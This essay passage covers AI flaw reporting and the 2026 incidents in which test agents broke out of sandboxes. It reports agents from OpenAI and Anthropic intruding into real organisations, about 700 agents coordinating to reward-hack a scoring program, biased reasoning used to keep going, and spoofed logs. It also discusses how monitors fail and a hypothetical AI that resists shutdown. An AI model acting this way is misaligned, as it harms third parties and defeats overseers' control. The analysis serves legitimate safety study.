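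Open weights also help with repair. Like the sites that had Berkeley's source code in 1988, owners of an open-weight model can study and retrain it without the developer's permission, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. They can also keep a version they prefer, while users of a hosted model must accept whatever the company provides.

### What counts as a flaw

Before anyone can repair a model, someone has to report the fault and the developer has to accept that it is one. The usual definition of a software vulnerability does not cover a chatbot that flatters people, because no security policy forbids flattery. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposed a separate disclosure process for AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues widened the definition to cover violations of any policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or undesirable effects.

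Under that definition, GPT-4o's sycophancy was a flaw because it broke OpenAI's own Model Spec. Flaws are harder to identify when no written policy covers the behaviour. For example, one user may want a chatbot to challenge a risky plan, while another may want it to keep its opinions to itself. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to report involves value judgements that others may dispute.

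A single bad answer is also weak evidence, since the model may answer the same question well the next time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This would help developers decide which flaws to fix first and compare the rate before and after a repair.

### One report for many developers

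The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but AI developers have no routine like the joint release of patches for Kaminsky's flaw in 2008. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 flaw-reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might share the problem.

The 12 systems also differed in the reports they accepted and the information they requested. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Google recognised four categories of prompt-based attack, but only three qualified for its AI vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these systems existed.

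Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a free online form for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, although a detailed report can have up to 30.

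The form then produces a report that both people and computers can read. The person reporting the flaw can download it or choose where to send it, and the site does not store it. Based on the model involved, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, including developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC, the centre set up after the Morris worm. One submission can replace several forms.

This settles who receives a report, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. Vendors with a shared software flaw can agree on a date to release their patches, but AI developers would each have to retrain or protect their own models, with different results, and some might not succeed. A report that goes to many companies is also more likely to leak, and nobody can recall the affected open-weight models while the companies prepare.

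### Protection for outside testers

People who test AI models without permission face some of the same legal risks as other security researchers. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for flattery or bias. A company may also close the account of a tester whose prompts break its terms of use.

Sexual images of children are a particular problem because a tester can break the law just by keeping the evidence. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Longpre and colleagues call legal protection for good-faith researchers essential, but a reporting form cannot provide it.

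### Whether FLARE-AI will help

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the designers then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. In July 2026 it was running as a demonstration, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. CMU, which hosts CERT/CC, suggested that FLARE-AI could form part of the reporting chain for a proposed federal clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity.

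FLARE-AI would probably have made little difference to GPT-4o's flattery. Users noticed it within days, and OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the release. The form is more likely to help with flaws that few people encounter or that several developers share. If it makes reporting much easier, developers will need enough staff to check the reports, as open-source maintainers learned in 2026.

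## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Developers test new models in sandboxes so that the models' mistakes do no harm outside. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during such tests. The renderer in Chrome's sandbox becomes dangerous only when an outsider takes it over, but an agent pursuing a goal can plan a way around a sandbox on its own if the sandbox is in the way.

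### The incidents

In July, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents got past the controls that isolated them and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The agents' models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure their full abilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

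Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The same outside partner built all four tests. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

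| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 systems installed it | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
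| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

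### A faulty sandbox and a persistent program

A configuration mistake can happen with any software. If researchers studying WannaCry had accidentally left their test machine online, the worm would have attacked real computers too. But WannaCry could only repeat the steps its programmers had written, while Mythos 5 ran into several obstacles and tried something else after each one.

The incidents differ in how far poor isolation and the model's own behaviour contributed to them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, while somebody had left Anthropic's models online, so they did not technically escape. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. In the British case, the testers intended the model to have internet access, so only its own behaviour can explain the unauthorised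 actions.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that security practices three decades old still decide the outcome. This explains Anthropic's four cases well, since closing the connection would have been enough. It explains less about the British case, which had no barrier to repair, or about why OpenAI's agents were trying to get out at all.

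Anthropic at first took a view close to McKerchar's. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had often written that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

### Anthropic's judgement of its models

After a longer investigation, Anthropic identified two faults in its models. The models interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm (recklessness).

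The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its original run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results without the earlier parts of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but did so less often while pursuing the task.

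The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The original instructions had not specified which systems were part of the exercise, so better instructions might have helped in that case. The internal research model had originally stopped on its own, but it continued attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

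Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It considered the incidents serious but not a new kind of fault.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

The best outside account of the OpenAI case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

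Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents apparently wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title as the report that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats.

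Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. GPT-4o's flattery also earned high scores, but its effects stayed within conversations. These agents could act on other computers, and they broke into another company's systems in trying to improve a score.

The number of agents also makes confinement harder. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds a gap is

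1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. If the agents can share messages, the rest can then use the same gap. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents search independently. But a barrier that nearly always holds against one agent may still fail against a large group.

### Why least privilege costs more for an agent

Least privilege barely reduces a renderer's usefulness because its job is narrow, and the user rarely notices what it cannot do. An agent, however, is useful because it can do many things. To repair a program, for example, it may need to read the code, run it, install other software and look something up online. Its owner cannot list exactly which permissions it needs without first working out most of the repair.

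Owners therefore tend to give an agent broad permissions, often their own. OpenAI describes an internal agent that noticed something missing and, for no good reason, began exploring other machines its user was running. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. The permissions limited access by employee, not by task. OpenAI judged the episode low in severity. Narrower permissions could have prevented it, but somebody would have had to set them for each task.

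Adding protection after work has started is also expensive and slow. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

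Making an agent less persistent could reduce the risk, but persistence is part of what makes it useful. In September OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August to strengthen its research systems. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise still gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation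 of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers in two independent layers.

On 18 November OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 summarises the main protections at each stage. In the table, alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that look for dangerous requests or actions.

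| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

The most advanced models are now trained without live internet access. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break through the barriers so that staff can find gaps. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

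OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff can also use to stop jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also halts it if the system itself fails. Researchers do not have to remember to build an off switch into each program. But in September, most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop. The automatic stop could therefore save more time than the central switch, if the monitoring system notices the problem.

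OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

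Isolation protects only the research stage. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI isolates research models because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, but it relies more on alignment once a model leaves isolation. The model has passed further tests of its behaviour by then, and safety then depends heavily on how well those tests predict what it will do with real access.

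### What would show that the controls work

A few months without a known incident would be weak evidence that agents had stopped leaving their test environments. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who examined 1,000 runs would have a 96 percent chance of finding nothing. Anthropic also missed its fourth incident on the first search, so a clean record may only mean that incidents were overlooked.

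Results from OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers would be more useful if the company published how many attempts its models made, how much computing power they used and how often they succeeded. A falling success rate at constant effort would suggest that the barriers were improving. Without a measure of effort, the results would be as hard to interpret as the decline in OpenBSD's flaw reports. OpenAI would also have to repeat the tests with each stronger model.

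The monitoring also needs to be tested. OpenAI could stage harmless breaches without warning the staff on duty, then measure how many they caught and how long each job ran before it stopped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections on the company's public products would have detected the July incident as unsafe. That is encouraging, but by then OpenAI knew what to look for.

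Anthropic's tests show why monitors should not depend too heavily on a model's own explanations. The company's live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. The model and the monitor would then have failed for the same reason.

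It is harder to test whether a model would behave well if its sandbox failed. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was correct. The results suggest an improvement but cannot show how often either newer model would attack a real system.

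Outside investigators could check these results, given enough time and trustworthy records. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed, so developers need logs that agents cannot alter. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for investigators to assess whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes of an incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate its incidents. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

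## Whether the record of computing is a good guide to AI

The agents that left their test environments in 2026 did limited damage, and people could study what happened and add barriers. Most computer failures since the Morris worm have ended similarly. Writers on AI disagree about whether that record is a reason to expect AI failures to stay manageable or only shows that computers have so far been too limited to cause anything worse.

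### Putting defences where the harm occurs

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Doctorow had said much the same about computers, where the obstacle is predicting what a program will do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the obstacle for a model is that it lacks the context to tell whether a use is harmful.

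Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. An attacker might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a file. The text is an ordinary work email because the harm is in the file, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to be placed where attackers use a model's output. Mail filters and lists of malicious websites work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

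Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user does with them, so models should refuse to make them, and the same goes for reproducing copyrighted text from memory. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. Developers may still choose to block all nudity, which restricts users far less than blocking all email would. Narayanan and Kapoor also think their argument is weaker for accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. And a company that hosts a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and learn much more about the user's intentions than it could from a single request.

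The phishing example works because the model does only one step. An agent that chooses the victims, writes the messages and builds the harmful attachment has most of the context that a model writing only the email lacks. In the 2026 incidents, nobody was misusing the models, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 could often identify their target as real. Training the model to behave well therefore matters more for agents than the email example suggests. Such training still cannot stop an attacker who divides the work among several models so that each receives only a harmless piece.

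### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor widened their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They argued that trying to identify AI's risks before anyone uses it works badly because those risks are hard to foresee. They preferred resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", an idea they took from earlier writers on new technologies. Measures to build resilience include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, legal protection for researchers, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks.

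They opposed relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. A single leak could end that protection. If many products depended on the same few models, they would also share those models' flaws, much as the worms of the 2000s spread easily because so many computers ran Windows.

The essay also predicts that organisations will be slow to use AI where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether somebody will commit a crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have reason to be careful. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In those tests, the tool's inputs had included whether a doctor had already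 prescribed antibiotics.

Developers' caution is one answer to the fear that an AI system might take an order too literally and cause a disaster. A robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would fail at that errand, and its makers would redesign it long before giving it more important work.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use computing as a precedent for AI. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with bug bounties, automated testing, safer browsers and better patching instead of restricting access to computers. They concede that this was not "smooth or painless". For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real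 risk. They blame politics for the neglect of resilience, because resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

Nobody could list a computer's failures in advance, so unknown risks do not distinguish AI from computing. Yet the journalist Derek Thompson thought AI justified unusual government powers because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge from it. A better reason for such powers would be that AI agents can act on their own.

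### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

The breakouts of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at a particular skill such as hacking. In their earlier essay on misuse, they had judged that using openly available models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that better agents would shift the advantage to attackers.

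The admission about development affects the argument from slow adoption, because a hospital's caution protects it only from the AI systems it chooses to use. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents that broke into its systems, and OpenAI had not yet released them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem. They now want more investment in methods for controlling agents, and legal liability for companies whose agents do harm. Unlike security experts who think old methods are enough, they accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and said it must become central.

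Narayanan accepts that the comparison with earlier technologies might stop working. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. People who think such a discontinuity is close can accept much of the historical argument and still reject its use as a guide.

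### Why society put up with insecure computers

The mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko gave the boldest reading of computing's record in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. According to its abstract, which Schneier posted in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, the world was doing remarkably well and had suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that people had long warned of. Odlyzko wrote that society had mostly managed with makeshift adaptations of protections from the physical world, an approach he called "chewing gum and baling wire."

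In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko explained that most damaging attacks would have failed if the victims had taken precautions that experts had recommended for decades. He thought the victims had not bothered because they mainly faced ordinary crime and mistakes, which businesses already knew how to survive. He wanted businesses to spend more on recovery, above all on backups that an attacker cannot easily corrupt. The systems that run these backups can be small enough for engineers to prove them correct.

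Odlyzko even saw some benefit in messy code, because it confuses attackers too, so they seldom get in without leaving traces. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spread beyond its target, and experts used its coding style and variable names to work out who had probably written it.

Odlyzko said that there would "surely be" a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", but he thought only a sophisticated attacker with ample resources and time could cause one, which in practice meant states and perhaps some terrorist or criminal groups. AI weakens that assumption. No hostile state planned the attack on Hugging Face, and AI agents can now do much of the work that used to need a skilled team. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12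 months. That forecast, made in an essay calling for AI companies to accept more outside scrutiny, has not come true.

The absence of a giant disaster is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose such a disaster had a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in the 38 years since the Morris worm would be

0.98<sup>38</sup> ≈ 0.46

or 46 percent. Those quiet years are enough to be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance was below about 7.6 percent, and even that assumes that the chance stayed the same throughout.

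### Failures that leave nobody to learn from them

Odlyzko's argument holds only if someone is left to make repairs after a failure. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, argues that an AI failure might leave no one to make them.

The essay's best example is cross-site scripting, a relative of SQL injection in which text from an attacker runs as code in another visitor's browser. The practitioner tested one organisation's website every year and found the same flaw every time, because its programmers kept adding filters to block the latest attack when they should have changed how the site sent text to browsers. The industry needed a long time and many real examples to understand the proper repair. The essay argues that researchers working on advanced AI may not get such examples, because the first real failure "has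 a high chance of killing us".

After a decade in the field, the practitioner spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found practical ones for only about 80 percent of the flaws in web applications. This supports the claim that advanced AI will have flaws its makers did not foresee, but it does not show that any of them would be fatal. The practitioner admits to having no specific chain of events in mind, only an intuition from 20 years of watching software fail. The argument that flaws would lead to extinction also depends on an AI system having both the ability to cause a catastrophe and some reason to do things that lead to one.

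Pessimists usually point to an AI system's goals as the reason the record of computing may be a poor guide. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve less if somebody switches it off or retrains it. A capable system might therefore behave well during testing, copy itself to other machines, or interfere with the software that installs fixes. The WannaCry worm could not respond when Marcus Hutchins registered a web address found in its code, which stopped it from spreading. A system that noticed and understood what he was doing could have switched to another address.

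Some layers of protection only delay an intruder long enough for staff to respond. They are much less useful against an attacker that can plan and carry out its next step before anybody has read the alert.

*AI as Normal Technology* treats deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other models to look for signs of deception, and a deceptive model would still face the defences that protect banks and power stations from human criminals. These are real advantages, but a monitor similar to the model it checks may make the same mistake.

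### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Both sides found support in the breakouts. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The two had predicted that AI's dangers would grow gradually, and if they are right, small failures will keep coming before large ones. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, also judged that the immediate consequences were limited, but noted that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

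Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, put more weight on how the events built up. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an article marking the book's first anniversary, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They did not attack other companies until July, when the public first heard about them.

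On that timeline, the early warning that Kapoor and Narayanan expected did arrive, but outsiders could learn nothing from it for about two months. Anthropic took even longer to notice its fourth incident. Gradual growth in the danger helps only if people detect each failure and respond before a larger one follows. The summer's events are good evidence that small failures come first, but they give little reason to think that developers notice them quickly.

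### Whether learned systems are less brittle

Optimists also reply that security experts bring habits from a more fragile technology. Changing one bit of an ordinary program can crash it, whereas removing a few randomly chosen weights from a language model barely changes its answers. A model can often infer what a badly worded request was supposed to mean, where a program would carry out a faulty instruction exactly as written. They also suspect that the security profession is biased toward warning, because an expert loses little by predicting a failure that never happens but looks foolish after dismissing a real danger.

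Learned systems can tolerate random damage, but a model that would survive the loss of many weights may still obey a one-line instruction hidden in a CV. People can also remove much of a model's good behaviour with a little retraining. Learned systems may therefore have fewer freak accidents than ordinary software without being any safer under attack.

The reply also does not help with a system that pursues the wrong goal effectively. Such a system is harder to stop the more damage and confusion it can tolerate.

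### What an average loss can hide

Two people can agree on every past loss and still disagree about the future if most of the danger lies in rare, very large failures. A Pareto distribution is a simple model of such losses. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss is larger than *x* is

1 ÷ x<sup>a</sup>

where *a* is the tail index. A smaller index means more very large losses. When *a* is above 1, the average loss is a ÷ (a − 1). When it is 1 or less, the average is infinite, which means that the average of the losses seen so far never settles down and tends to keep rising as more of them happen.

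| Tail index | Average loss | Losses above 1,000 | Share of expected loss that they cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | No fixed share |
| 0.7 | Infinite | 1 in 126 | No fixed share |

The second row shows how a good record can mislead. Losses above 1,000 account for half of the expected loss, but after 500 failures a society would still have a 78 percent chance of never having seen a loss that large. Its average loss would then probably be around 5.5, half the expected loss, and it could not tell from its records that this was too low.

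Researchers have reached different conclusions about the tail for data breaches. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in each breach, which would put breaches in the bottom row. In 2016 Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that breach sizes were a good fit for a log-normal distribution, which also produces occasional huge losses but has a finite average. Both studies counted records, and the financial cost of a cyberattack is much harder to measure, as the tenfold disagreement over WannaCry shows.

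Real losses are always finite. With a tail index of 0.7, counting every loss above a million as exactly a million gives an average of about 208, and raising the limit to a billion gives about 1,670. The average therefore depends mainly on the largest possible loss, which cannot be inferred from past losses. For data breaches, that limit is roughly the number of records that exist, but the two sides disagree about what it is for AI.

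Past records also can't include a failure that killed everyone, however likely one was, because nobody would have survived to look back on it.

A technology can also improve the everyday record while making the worst case more likely. *A Rubicon* (2018), an essay by Geer, cites Earl Wiener's rule that digital devices "tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors". CrowdStrike's software, for example, blocked attacks on individual computers every day, and then one faulty file crashed millions of them at once. If businesses hand more decisions to a few AI models, they may make fewer small mistakes and occasionally all make the same large one.

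A tolerable average loss in the past cannot rule out a heavier tail of losses for AI than for computing, but none of this shows that AI has one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the uncertainty is deep but object to settling policy by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. They note that no set of similar past events exists from which to estimate the probability, that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude, and that calculations with infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the worst fears are right. Many pessimists could support these measures too, though they would not think them enough.

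### What people kept off computers

Computing may also look safe partly because people were careful about what they trusted to it. Geer wrote in *A Rubicon* that if relying on something creates a risk, the logical choice is to stop relying on it or to reduce the risk. Organisations were slow to give computers control of the most dangerous processes, and they often kept a way to carry on by hand. When WannaCry locked the NHS's computers, staff could still use pen and paper. Odlyzko recommended that businesses join backup communication networks, which he suggested could even include amateur radio. If so, the good record comes from computers used selectively and with a fallback, and it is weaker evidence about computers on which everything depends.

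Schneier expected the protection to weaken. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* (2019), he worried that once computers could act on the physical world by themselves, their security would become "a matter of life and death".

Supporters of the precedent can answer that selective use and manual backups are also lessons from computing, which AI's users can apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption suggests that some already do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving itself. A valve that only a person can turn is one such limit.

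Fallbacks protect an organisation when its own tools fail, but they do less against an agent that breaks in from outside, particularly one that looks for the backups first. Fallbacks also deteriorate when nobody uses them. A hospital that has not kept paper records for ten years will have staff who never learned to keep them, and a bank that has replaced its human analysts cannot rehire them quickly.

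Software repair shows how pressure to depend on AI builds. In 2026 people were still checking AI-found flaws by hand and had fallen far behind. The obvious way to clear such a backlog is to let AI do the checking too, but that would remove the part of the process that still works without AI. Regulators could measure such dependence by having hospitals, banks and power companies run for a day with their AI systems switched off, much as some companies already rehearse losing a data centre.
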